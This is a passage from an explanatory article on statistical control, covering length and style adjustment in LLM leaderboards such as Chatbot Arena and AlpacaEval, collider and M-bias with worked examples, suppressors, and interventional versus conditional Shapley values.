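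P(A beats B) = logistic[β_A − β_B + γ₁(length) + γ₂(headers) + γ₃(bold) + γ₄(lists)]

They divide each difference in length by the sum of the two lengths, so 20 extra tokens count for more in a short answer than in a long one.

In both regressions, the model terms give the log-odds of winning when the two answers have the same length and, for the Arena, the same formatting. The length coefficient measures how the log-odds differ between contests that involve the same models but have larger or smaller differences in length. AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, while the Arena uses one for all models.

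Li and colleagues call length a confounder, though they add that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. In a causal graph, a confounder must affect which model wrote the answer, and length cannot do this because the site chooses the models before either writes anything. Length is an effect of the model and, if voters respond to it, a mediator.

Calling length a mediator instead of a confounder changes what the result means, but not the regression itself. Because length is a mediator, the original ranking already estimates the total effect on people's votes of replacing one model with another. The adjusted ranking is meant to estimate a direct effect, so it is reliable only to the extent that the conditions for estimating direct effects hold. If length were a confounder, the original ranking would be biased and the adjusted one would correct it.

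### Which style features matter most

Li and colleagues concluded from the coefficients that length was the dominant style factor and that formatting had second-order effects. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emoji and the answer's tone, as classified by a language model. They also fitted a regression without length and formatting.

| Feature | Coefficient, all features | Coefficient, emoji and tone only |
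|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | |
| Headers | 0.0290 | |
| Lists | 0.0201 | |
| Bold | 0.0135 | |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

The length coefficient is about eight times the next largest formatting coefficient. Controlling for length and formatting reduces the coefficient of a very positive tone by about a third. This removes part of the effect of enthusiasm if enthusiasm makes answers longer, but it removes confounding if enthusiastic answers tend to be longer for some other reason. The table doesn't contain enough information to determine which is true.

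The effect of tone also depends on the request. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them, as Chen and colleagues suggest. They warn that their analysis is observational and that a positive tone may accompany better answers.

Length does not dominate in every dataset either. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Their full regression covers 127,092 votes on 116 models, and its features include formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference between the two answers raised the odds of winning by 8.3% for length, 11.0% for bold text and 16.8% for their main measure of vocabulary variety. When they controlled for the models and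 formatting but not for length or language, the figure for bold text on the same votes was 20.4%. Longer answers tend to contain more bold text and more lists, so each coefficient depends on which other features the regression includes.

### How well length control works

Dubois and colleagues tested their method by asking the same models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. These are some of the resulting win rates, in per cent, before and after length control:

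| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

On the original measure, Claude 2.1 scored higher when asked for detail than GPT-4 Turbo did when asked to be concise. Length control restores the expected order and reduces the range of GPT-4 Turbo's scores from 41.4 to 9.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that length control makes the test harder to game, but weaker evidence that the adjusted score measures quality, because asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length. Claude 2.1's score still rises when it is asked for detail, which could reflect more useful answers or incomplete control for length.

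Length control also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07 for the difference). But the Arena did not introduce style control until later that year, so this comparison used Arena rankings that still rewarded length. The higher correlation suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's judgments favoured long answers more than people's did, and that the adjustment brought the two closer together. It does not show that either ranking isolates the content of the answers.

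Dubois and colleagues also showed how someone could exploit the adjustment. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Short answers were now always bad, and a simple version of the regression attributed this to their length. It therefore predicted that the model would do well if its answers were longer, and its win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. The cuts had deliberately introduced confounding between the mediator, length, and the outcome. A penalty on the length coefficient, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first, reduced the win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the original figure.

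D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) object in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that the method may violate positivity, the assumption that the data include both long and short answers from each model. If a model always writes more than the baseline, the regression has to extrapolate to estimate how good its answers would be at the baseline's length.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' own experiments may contain an example. After one kind of training, a model's answers grew by 1,883 characters on average and its length-controlled win rate rose by 6.99 points, but it gained at most 2.45 points on MixEval-Hard, a test whose questions have known answers. After a different kind of training, the same model's answers grew by 520 characters and its length-controlled win rate rose by only 5.08 points, but it gained up to 7.65 points on MixEval-Hard. On a later edition of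 MixEval-Hard, the two gains were closer, at 5.05 and 5.95 points. They suggest that the violation of positivity may explain these results, but did not test it.

The form of the regression makes the explanation plausible. If nearly all of a model's answers are far longer than the baseline's, tanh is close to 1 for every instruction. The length term is then almost constant, so the data cannot separate it from the model term. Because the length coefficient is penalized, the regression attributes most of any advantage from length to the model term. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting such a model for shorter and longer answers to supply the missing variation in length.

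### What happens if useful content makes answers longer

An answer that covers more of what the user needs will usually be longer. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting for example that a step-by-step explanation can make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. They planned randomised trials to address it.

The two linear examples above apply here if X is the model, useful content is the first mediator and length is the control. Suppose that the better model adds one unit of content, each unit of content adds one unit of length, and the judge rewards only content. Length is then a consequence of the mediator. Controlling for it reduces the model's advantage from 1 to 0.5 and gives length a coefficient of 0.5, so the judge appears biased towards long answers even though it isn't. If the judge also rewards length, we have the example with two mediators. The model's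 advantage from content is still 0.5 instead of 1, and the length coefficient is 1.5 instead of 1.

The better model's coefficient falls even further if the model also pads its answers. If it adds one unit of filler and the judge ignores filler, the coefficient falls to 0, although the model's answers are one unit better.

Even if we could measure content, controlling for it would not solve this, because content is what the ranking is supposed to reward. We need to know how judges respond to length when the content stays the same. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language models as judges by adding mostly filler to some answers and cutting others short. A judge that responds only to length should prefer the longer answer in both cases. Claude slightly preferred the answers without filler but chose the complete answer over the truncated one 96% of the time. All five judges could recognise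 a more complete answer. For a judge like Claude, a positive length coefficient would mostly reflect content.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found a similar pattern when language models graded answers against a list of criteria. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74 for the six judges. The longer answers scored higher because they met more of the criteria. But a model whose answers were 2.3 times as long as another's did no better on average (0.868 against 0.875). Adjusting for length using the pattern within questions would mark down the wordier model even though the judges had not favoured it.

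People may respond to length more than these judges do. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared outputs that the researchers had designed to differ in quality, and the better output was nearly always longer. When the researchers regenerated the outputs so that the better one was shorter, its win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The average of the two figures, 57.0%, estimates the win rate at equal length. By this estimate, about two thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. *JudgmentBench* notes that the longer outputs may have contained more useful analysis, and that rewriting them may have also changed their quality. An experiment on length has the same weakness as the regression if it also changes the content.

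The French votes are also consistent with longer answers being more complete, up to a point. A difference of one standard deviation in length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% when answers were shorter than the median, and by 6.3% when they were longer. Voters who liked length itself, but liked each extra paragraph a little less, would produce the same pattern.

Zilinskas and colleagues then checked whether adjusted rankings agree better with tests of capability. Their full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the rank correlation was 0.717 for the original ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven capability measures they examined. These differences are too uncertain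 to show that the adjustment makes a ranking worse, but they don't support the view that it reveals the more capable models. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from their data how much of the adjustment removes bias and how much removes quality.

### Current practice

Many rankings still use such controls. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) compares methods of training language models with Arena-Hard-v2, an automated test whose Bradley-Terry regression includes a length term. Compar:IA shows its style-controlled ranking by default. On 27 July 2026, turning the control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

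Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also controls for the time an answer takes to load. Users preferred slower answers, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought, though Scale AI acknowledges that unobserved confounders could explain this apparent preference. Models that reason at length before answering are slower, and the reasoning may also improve the answer. Reasoning would then be the mediator and loading time a consequence of it, like Z in the first example. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd place to 7th.

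Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking has been shown without style control by default since August 2025, because style has different effects in search. In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to its regressions for votes collected mid-conversation. One corrects for voters' preference for the answer on the left. The other corrects for the advantage a model has when a model from the same company wrote the earlier answers. These terms are easier to justify than a length term, because the content of the new answer doesn't affect its position or which model wrote the earlier answers.

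Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, saying what the adjustment removes, and running experiments that vary the presentation of identical content. Such experiments could also improve the adjustment by measuring how much filler alone changes people's votes. The adjustment could then subtract that amount, just as the two-step calculation above subtracts the true effect of M₂, instead of using a length coefficient estimated from answers that differ in content. For a judge that ignores filler, that amount would be zero.

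## Controlling for a collider

Adding the award to the tutoring regression made tutoring's coefficient negative because the award is a collider. Controlling for a common effect makes its causes informative about each other, and the earlier example of cars that won't start shows how strong this can be.

Suppose one car in ten has a flat battery and, independently, one in ten has an empty tank. Then 19% of cars won't start, and about 53% of those have an empty tank. If the battery in one of those cars is good, the tank must be empty. If the battery is flat, the chance of an empty tank falls back to 10%, because the battery already explains why the car won't start.

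In a linear model, the same thing happens by subtraction, as in the earlier example of job levels. Being a man did not affect pay there, but it had a coefficient of −0.5 because men needed less skill to reach the same level.

Harel and colleagues describe a case where controlling for a collider could mislead a medical researcher. Smokers chew more gum, doctors advise people with earaches to chew gum, and nobody has recorded who smokes. Earaches alone are unrelated to cancer, but they help predict it once gum is in the model, because a gum chewer without an earache is more likely to be a smoker. Gum would have a positive coefficient and earaches a negative one, so earaches would seem to prevent cancer. Harel and colleagues worry instead that the researcher will take gum for a cure, which a positive coefficient would not suggest.

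### A breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, work through an example with realistic numbers. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose G to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten a breakfast containing C grams of carbohydrate. Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise.

The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake at breakfast (C) is normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. 15% of patients have diabetes, which is independent of carbohydrate intake. Glucose (G) is a collider because carbohydrate intake and diabetes both affect it. We can derive the probability of diabetes given G and C in three steps.

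1. Subtract the part of glucose that does not depend on diabetes: R = G − 85 − 0.4C. R is normal with a standard deviation of 10, and its mean is 40 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the others.
2. Take the logarithm of the ratio of these two normal densities at R. This is [R² − (R − 40)²] / (2 × 10²) = 0.4R − 8.
3. Add the log-odds of diabetes before the test, ln(0.15/0.85) = −1.73.

The result is

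log-odds of diabetes = 0.4G − 0.16C − 43.7.

With enough data, a logistic regression will converge to these coefficients. The glucose coefficient, 40/10², is the consequence part of the earlier formula for linear coefficients, and the carbohydrate coefficient, −(40 × 0.4)/10², is the collider part.

At a given glucose level, each extra 25 grams of carbohydrate divides the predicted odds of diabetes by about 55. The model's predictions for a patient with a glucose reading of 130 show that this use of carbohydrate is correct.

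| Carbohydrate at breakfast | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 18% |
| 20 g | 99% |
| 100 g | 0.04% |

A large breakfast, unlike a small one, explains the high glucose reading. Across all patients, the best diagnosis from glucose alone is wrong 5.0% of the time, and also knowing the size of the breakfast reduces this to 1.5%.

Breakfast has no effect on diabetes in these equations, so the negative coefficient does not mean that carbohydrate protects against it. The coefficient is negative because, of two patients with the same high glucose reading, the one who ate less carbohydrate is more likely to have diabetes, since breakfast explains less of the reading. If one patient eats 25 grams more, glucose rises by 10 units and the log-odds change by 0.4 × 10 − 0.16 × 25 = 0, so the model's prediction stays the same. According to Martin and Haufe, Shapley values also give carbohydrate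 a misleading negative relevance.

Controlling for a collider can also reverse the sign of a real cause's coefficient. In a second invented example, Martin and Haufe let body mass index (BMI) raise the log-odds of diabetes by 0.1 per unit, and let both BMI and diabetes raise average blood sugar. Their equations imply that if we add average blood sugar to the model, one more unit of BMI at a BMI of 25 is associated with a 4.9 decrease in the log-odds. This is the sum of the causal effect, 0.1, and the collider's contribution, −5. The collider's contribution is this large because diabetes raises average blood sugar by ten times the standard deviation of the noise in blood sugar.

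Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear models and compared a predictor's coefficient before and after adding a second predictor. When the second predictor was a collider on nearly all the relevant paths, the two coefficients usually differed widely. The coefficients matched when the researchers set the second predictor by intervention, which removes the arrows into it.

### Suppressors

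Carbohydrate improves the diagnosis by removing noise from the glucose reading. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give the simplest example. We want to recover a signal s from two measurements:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here d is a disturbance independent of the signal. The solution is s = x₁ − x₂, so the weights are 1 and −1. Someone who reads their sizes as importance will conclude that the two measurements contribute equally, although x₂ contains nothing about the signal. Gjølbye and colleagues suggest that a model for predicting epilepsy might likewise use a sensor over a healthy brain region to remove noise from the recording of an affected one. An explanation that highlights both regions could lead a doctor to look for disease in the healthy one.

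The graph is the same as in the breakfast example. The first measurement, x₁, is a collider of s and d, and including it in the regression connects x₂ to the signal. If s and d have variance 1, x₁ alone explains half the variance of the signal, x₂ alone explains none, and together they explain all of it. The second measurement therefore helps predict the signal, but only when the first is also included.

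Martin and Haufe note that older definitions of suppression partly contradict each other and that some make sense only for linear models. They define a suppressor causally, as any feature connected to the outcome by a path that contains a collider. By this definition, BMI in their second example is a suppressor even though it causes diabetes.

Other definitions of a suppressor depend only on the numbers and count any variable whose inclusion strengthens another's coefficient. In the earlier example of brand and price, suppose that a one-unit price rise lowered sales by 0.5 instead of 0.2. Adding brand strength would then change the price coefficient from −0.1 to −0.5, so brand strength would be a suppressor by the numerical definition. But it is an ordinary confounder, no collider is involved, and we should control for it when estimating the effect of price. The numerical definition does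 not distinguish it from glucose, even though controlling for glucose creates a false effect of breakfast.

### Controls caused by the outcome

A control can cause collider bias even if the predictor does not affect it directly. Suppose that training X raises salary Y by b, and that a bank sets a credit limit Z according to salary:

Y = bX + e₁

Z = Y + e₂

Both noise terms have variance 1. Regressing salary on training alone gives the correct coefficient, b. Adding the credit limit to the regression reduces it to b/2. Salary is a collider, because training and all the other causes of salary point into it, and the credit limit is an effect of salary. Among people with the same credit limit, those with less training tend to have more of the other things that raise salary.

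If training has no effect on salary, the graph has no arrow from training to salary, and salary is no longer a collider on any path from training. The coefficient on training is therefore 0 whether or not the regression controls for credit limit. Cinelli and colleagues conclude that a regression with such a control can still test whether an effect is zero, although it cannot measure the effect.

This exception disappears if the bank also considers training, so that Z = X + Y + e₂. The coefficient of training is then (b − 1)/2.

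| True effect of training | Limit depends on salary only | Limit depends on salary and training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last column, training that has no effect appears to lower salaries, and training that raises them by one unit appears to have no effect. The test also fails if the bank does not consider training but a hidden cause affects both training and the credit limit. An analyst therefore has to know what else affects the control variable to interpret the coefficient, whether it is zero or clearly nonzero.

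### Selecting a sample

Restricting a sample to certain cases also conditions on a variable. An analyst who studies only cars that won't start has controlled for whether the car starts, even though the regression contains no such predictor. Selection is therefore easy to overlook, and removing a control from the regression cannot undo it.

The birth-weight paradox is a well-known case. About sixty years ago, the epidemiologist Jacob Yerushalmy compared the babies of smokers and non-smokers. *Causation, Collision, and Confusion* gives the figures for babies with low birth weight.

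| Per 1,000 low-birth-weight babies | Mother did not smoke | Mother smoked |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 218 | 114 |
| Birth defects | 147 | 72 |

Both rates were about half as high when the mother smoked. Yerushalmy took this as evidence against the view that smoking interferes with a baby's development in the womb.

Collider bias is another explanation, which *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. Smoking lowers birth weight, but so do malnutrition and birth defects, which are much more dangerous. If a small baby's mother smoked, smoking is a likely reason for its size. If she did not, something else must have made the baby small, and it may well be one of the dangerous causes. Comparing small babies whose mothers smoked with those whose mothers did not therefore compares babies who are small for different reasons.

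This can reverse the apparent effect of smoking. Suppose that 2% of babies have a serious birth defect, whether or not their mothers smoke. Half of the babies with a defect have a low birth weight, and half of them die. Among babies without a defect, smoking doubles the risk of low birth weight from 6% to 12% and the risk of death from 1% to 2%.

| Per 1,000 babies in the group | Mother did not smoke | Mother smoked |
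|---|---|---|
| Deaths, all babies | 20 | 30 |
| Birth defects, low-birth-weight babies | 145 | 78 |
| Deaths, low-birth-weight babies | 81 | 58 |

Smoking raises the overall death rate by 50% and doesn't help any baby. Yet among small babies, the death rate is lower when the mother smoked. The rates of birth defects are also close to those Yerushalmy found.

An upper limit on the bias helps us judge how strong a hidden factor would have to be to produce the paradox in the real data. *Collider stratification bias II* (Banack, Mayeda and colleagues, 2024) describes such a limit for cases where the exposure affects the collider and a hidden factor affects both the collider and the outcome. Let p be the risk ratio between the hidden factor and the outcome, and q the risk ratio between the hidden factor and the collider. The limit is pq/(p + q − 1) for exposed people multiplied by the same expression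 for unexposed people. If p and q are both 4 in each group, the observed risk ratio can be wrong by a factor of up to 5.2.

Yerushalmy's death rates differ by a factor of 1.9. Assuming the four ratios are equal, each would have to be about 2.1 to produce this difference if smoking had no effect, or about 2.8 if smoking raised the risk of death by half. A serious birth defect could easily have effects this large, so collider bias is a plausible explanation, though this calculation cannot show that it accounts for the whole difference.

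*Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* examines a similar paradox in preeclampsia, which is dangerous for babies but can appear to protect them once an analysis separates out the deaths that result from preterm birth. Like low birth weight, preterm birth has several causes, and some are worse for the baby than others.

Adding a control can sometimes remove selection bias. Suppose a drug causes side effects that lead some patients to leave a trial, and patients in poor health also tend to leave. Analysing only those who stay opens the path drug → side effects → staying ← health → outcome. Even if nobody recorded health, we can block this path by controlling for side effects, provided they have no other link to the outcome. Cinelli and colleagues include a graph of this kind among their examples of useful post-treatment controls.

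One kind of selection also changes only the constant in a logistic regression. If the chance of entering the sample depends only on a yes-or-no outcome, selection multiplies everyone's odds of that outcome by the same factor, which leaves the other coefficients unchanged. Case-control studies, which recruit sick and healthy people separately, rely on this. It no longer holds if the exposure also affects who enters the sample.

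### Colliders that precede the treatment

So far, every collider has been an effect of the predictor or the outcome, and an analyst who uses only controls measured before the treatment would avoid these. But a collider can also come before the treatment. Suppose that two hidden variables, U₁ and U₂, affect a recorded variable Z:

X = U₁ + e₁

Z = U₁ + U₂ + e₂

Y = U₂ + e₃

All the variables on the right are independent with variance 1. The path X ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y looks like the letter M when drawn with the hidden causes at the top, so the error from controlling for Z is called M-bias. X has no effect on Y, and because Z blocks the path, regressing Y on X alone correctly gives a coefficient of 0.

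To find the coefficient when Z is also in the regression, we need the covariances. X has variance 2 and Z has variance 3. X and Z have a covariance of 1, as do Y and Z, and X and Y have a covariance of 0. Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, give the general formula, which follows from the normal equations:

coefficient of X = [Cov(Y,X)Var(Z) − Cov(Y,Z)Cov(X,Z)] / [Var(X)Var(Z) − Cov(X,Z)²]

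The coefficient on X is (0 × 3 − 1 × 1) / (2 × 3 − 1) = −0.2. Among cases with the same Z, those with a higher X tend to have a higher U₁, and therefore a lower U₂ and a lower Y.

We cannot tell from the data that Z is a bad control. It precedes the treatment and correlates with both X and Y, as a confounder would. With 100 cases, its coefficient of 0.4 would have a t-statistic of about 5. The same covariances would arise if Z affected both X and Y and each unit of X lowered Y by 0.2. We would then have to control for Z, and X and Y would be uncorrelated only because the effect of X happened to cancel the confounding exactly.

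Selection can also produce M-bias. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) considers a study of the effects of preterm delivery that includes only mothers without diabetes. A mother's socioeconomic status may affect both her risk of diabetes and her risk of preterm delivery. If a second hidden factor affects both diabetes and the outcome, this selection opens the path between that factor and socioeconomic status.

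### The dispute over pre-treatment variables

Many statisticians advise controlling for all available variables that precede the treatment, and Donald Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum have defended this advice. A randomised experiment balances every pre-treatment variable between the groups, so an observational study should come as close to this as it can. Matching the groups on more variables makes it more believable that the remaining differences in treatment are as good as random.

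Judea Pearl objected that this advice would mean controlling for Z in the graph above. Rubin had given the example of estimating the effect of smoking on lung cancer, with seat-belt use as a possible control. Pearl argued that seat-belt use may reflect both a person's attitude towards social norms, which also affects smoking, and their attitude towards health and safety, which also affects their risk of cancer. Controlling for seat-belt use would then associate the two attitudes with each other, and so connect smoking and cancer through them. Rubin replied that such a structure must be rare, because it requires several arrows to be completely absent.

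Ding and Miratrix calculated how much bias controlling for a collider causes. They scaled all variables to variance 1 and considered three graphs in which X has no effect on Y, so any nonzero coefficient of X is bias. The table gives this coefficient when every path coefficient is 0.2.

| Graph | Without Z | With Z |
|---|---|---|
| M-graph | 0 | −0.0016 |
| M-graph, with a correlation of 0.2 between the hidden causes | 0.008 | 0.006 |
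| M-graph, with Z also affecting X and Y | 0.056 | −0.0017 |

M-bias is small here because it is roughly the product of the coefficients along the path through Z, which has four arrows. A confounder that affects X and Y directly creates a path with only two. If every coefficient is 0.2, the confounder produces a bias of 0.04, 25 times the M-bias. Our example gave −0.2 because its coefficients, on the same scale, are between 0.58 and 0.71. Even then, a confounder that raised X and Y by one unit each would produce a larger bias of 0.5.

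Ding and Miratrix also doubt that exact M-graphs are common. In the seat-belt example, income or family background could affect both attitudes, and people who care about their health are less likely to smoke. Adding either relationship to the graph usually makes it better to control for seat-belt use. They conclude that controlling for all pre-treatment variables is reasonable in linear systems, except in extreme cases.

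Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepts the formulas but not this conclusion. Pearl compares the M-bias that a control would introduce with the confounding that would remain, without the control, if the hidden causes were correlated. Pearl puts M-bias at 21 to 33% of the confounding when the correlations are 0.2 to 0.3, and at 94 to 137% when they are 0.6 to 0.7. These figures omit a square in the denominator of Pearl's own formula, and the correct ranges are 20 to 30% and 69 to 92%. The two biases are still of similar size when the correlations are strong, but M-bias does not exceed confounding in this comparison.

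Pearl's second objection is that Ding and Miratrix mostly considered positive coefficients, for which M-bias and confounding partly cancel. If the two hidden causes are positively correlated but affect Z in opposite directions, the two biases add up, and controlling for Z increases the bias.

In *Reply to Professor Pearl's Comment*, Ding and Miratrix (2015) concede this point and agree that M-bias can be large when the variables almost determine one another. But they argue that unfavourable signs increase the bias by at most about 20% when all the correlations are equally strong, and say they found no such combination of signs in the published examples they surveyed.

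*M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes* (Thoemmes, 2015) tested these claims with millions of combinations of path coefficients between −0.9 and 0.9. The table gives the share of combinations in which controlling for Z changed the size of the bias by more than 0.05.

| Graph | Less bias with Z | Little difference | More bias with Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-graph, with correlated hidden causes | 6% | 81% | 13% |
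| M-graph, with Z also affecting X and Y | 62.5% | 32.5% | 5% |
| Both changes | 50% | 41% | 9% |

If Z has no effect on the treatment or the outcome, controlling for it rarely matters and is somewhat more likely to do harm than good. If Z is also a confounder, controlling for it usually helps. In the bottom row, the harmful cases increased the bias by an average of 2.42, which requires Z to predict X very closely. The percentages in the last column are shares of a grid of coefficients, though Thoemmes treats them as the chance of making things worse. Values such as 0.9 are as common as 0.1 in that grid, but correlations that strong are unusual in social and medical data. In a review of limits on the bias, Banack and colleagues report that M-bias is typically below 5%, but 10 to 25% when the variables interact or are very common.

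Some statisticians consider the vocabulary of causal graphs unnecessary. *Causal inference I recommend the classical approach* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, recommends imagining a controlled experiment and adjusting for differences between the groups before treatment. This approach rightly excludes the award, the credit limit and birth weight, since all three come after the treatment, but it gives no reason to exclude Z in the M-graph.

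According to the calculations, an analyst who knows little about a pre-treatment variable does better to control for it, because omitting a confounder usually does more damage than controlling for a collider between two weak hidden causes. The case for leaving the variable out is stronger if the analyst can name both hidden causes, has reason to think they are strong and unrelated, and doubts that the variable affects the treatment or the outcome. Thoemmes reports that a team studying chronic pain and depression, Thoemmes included, spent many hours on a graph and then controlled for all the pre-treatment variables. Thoemmes still thought the time well spent, because the discussion could have revealed a variable that would be harmful to control for.

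## Shapley values and other feature attributions

Analysts who distrust linear regression often fit a more flexible model, such as a neural network or a random forest, and then compute feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. These models can fit curves and interactions that a linear model misses. But they still predict the outcome from all their inputs at once, and conditioning on those inputs blocks and opens the same paths in the causal graph as it does in a regression.

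Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, tested a random forest and a neural network on the eight-predictor graph described earlier, in which X affects the outcome only through D and has a correlation of 0.92 with it. With all eight predictors, H, an effect of the outcome, had nearly all the importance in both the random forest's built-in scores and its Shapley values. For the neural network, K, D and H had the largest Shapley values. X scored as unimportant in both models, as it had in linear regression. Its score in the neural network was large only after Vowels removed H and D.

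### Shapley values for a linear model

LMG, discussed earlier, uses Shapley values to divide R² among the predictors. The same formula can divide up a single prediction. Let v(S) be the prediction we make from the features in a set S alone. With n features, the Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before j in a random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the prediction when we add feature j, over all possible orders.

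Sarpong and Commey restate Shapley's theorem of 1953, which singles out this formula as the only one that meets four conditions. The scores add up to the whole prediction, measured from the average. Interchangeable features get equal scores, and a feature that never changes v gets zero. If we add two games together, the scores add too. The theorem holds for any v, so it cannot tell us which v to use, and a fitted model cannot run with inputs missing. There are two common ways to fill them in:

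- Interventional Shapley values fill in the missing inputs with values drawn from the data, whatever the other inputs are.
- Conditional Shapley values fill them in with values that usually accompany the inputs we have.

The two versions generally differ when features are correlated.

In a linear model, the interventional version is easy to work out. Adding feature j replaces its average, μⱼ, with its actual value, xⱼ. This changes the prediction by the same amount in every order, so

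φⱼ = bⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ),

where bⱼ is the coefficient. In the regression of exam scores on tutoring, motivation, practice and the award, tutoring has a coefficient of −0.5. A student with two more units of tutoring than average therefore gets a tutoring score of −1, although tutoring raises exam results.

For the conditional version, take the regression on tutoring and motivation, which predicts X + Z. All averages are zero. From tutoring alone we would predict 1.5X, and from motivation alone 2Z. Averaging the two orders gives tutoring

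½(1.5X) + ½(X + Z − 2Z) = 1.25X − 0.5Z

and leaves 1.5Z − 0.25X for motivation. Suppose a student has two units of tutoring and average motivation. The interventional scores are 2 and 0, and the conditional scores are 2.5 and −0.5. Motivation gets a negative score because students with that much tutoring usually have more of it.

### Explaining the model or the world

Conditional Shapley values can give credit to an input that the model does not use. Suppose a model receives both tutoring and the award but predicts the exam score as 0.625 times the award. Tutoring helps predict the award, so it gets a conditional score of 0.78 per unit. Its interventional score is zero, which is what an auditor would want.

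Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued for the interventional version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2020). A model's inputs are the only causes of its output, and we can change one input while leaving the others as they are. The model's causal graph therefore has one arrow from each input to the output and no confounders, even if the features affect one another in the world. So we can correctly calculate what happens when we set some inputs by filling in the missing ones independently of those we set.

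This is a good argument about model use, but the interventional calculation can include combinations of inputs that never occur. If a model takes height in both centimetres and inches, the calculation includes people whose two heights disagree, and the scores depend on the model's behaviour for those people. Users also have to check which version they are getting. According to Sarpong and Commey, TreeSHAP, a fast method for models made of decision trees, offers both versions, while KernelSHAP, which works for any model, uses the interventional one by default.

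Of the four questions about importance, interventional values address the one about model use. Conditional values come closer to measuring predictive relevance, but they average a feature's contribution over subsets of the other features instead of measuring what it adds to all of them. Neither version measures a total or direct effect, since reversing the arrow between motivation and tutoring would leave every score above unchanged. Vowels agrees that attributions can describe a model, but notes that researchers in psychology, genetics and epidemiology use them to learn about the world.

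### Intervening on the context

Martin and Haufe also want scores that describe the world, so their v is the best possible prediction of the outcome from the features in S. With this v, ordinary Shapley values give the size of a patient's breakfast a role in diabetes, because glucose is a collider. Their alternative, cc-Shapley (for "causal context"), observes the feature we want to score and sets the other features, its context, by intervention. For a feature Xⱼ and a context S, the calculation has four steps:

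1. Take the causal graph with its structural equations, and delete the arrows into the variables in S.
2. Give those variables random values and simulate all the others.
3. In the simulated data, fit one model that predicts the outcome from S and Xⱼ, and another that uses S alone.
4. Subtract the second prediction from the first, which gives E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

The cc-Shapley value averages these differences over all contexts, with the usual Shapley weights. Intervening on the context variables removes the arrows into them, so they cannot be colliders and the intervention opens no paths. Any feature d-separated from the outcome therefore gets a score of exactly zero.

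For a patient with a glucose reading of 130, the breakfast equations give these scores, in percentage points of risk:

| Carbohydrate at breakfast | Shapley, carbohydrate | Shapley, glucose | cc-Shapley, carbohydrate | cc-Shapley, glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 g | 40.8 | 43.6 | 0 | 43.6 |
| 100 g | −8.8 | −6.1 | 0 | −6.1 |

The glucose scores are the same in both versions because nothing in the graph affects breakfast, so setting it is equivalent to observing it. Knowing the size of the breakfast still makes the glucose reading more informative, but glucose gets all the credit. As a result, the cc-Shapley scores no longer add up to the difference between the patient's risk and the average risk. In the first row, that difference is 84.4 points (99.4% minus 15%). The ordinary scores sum to 84.4, but the cc-Shapley scores account for only 43.6.

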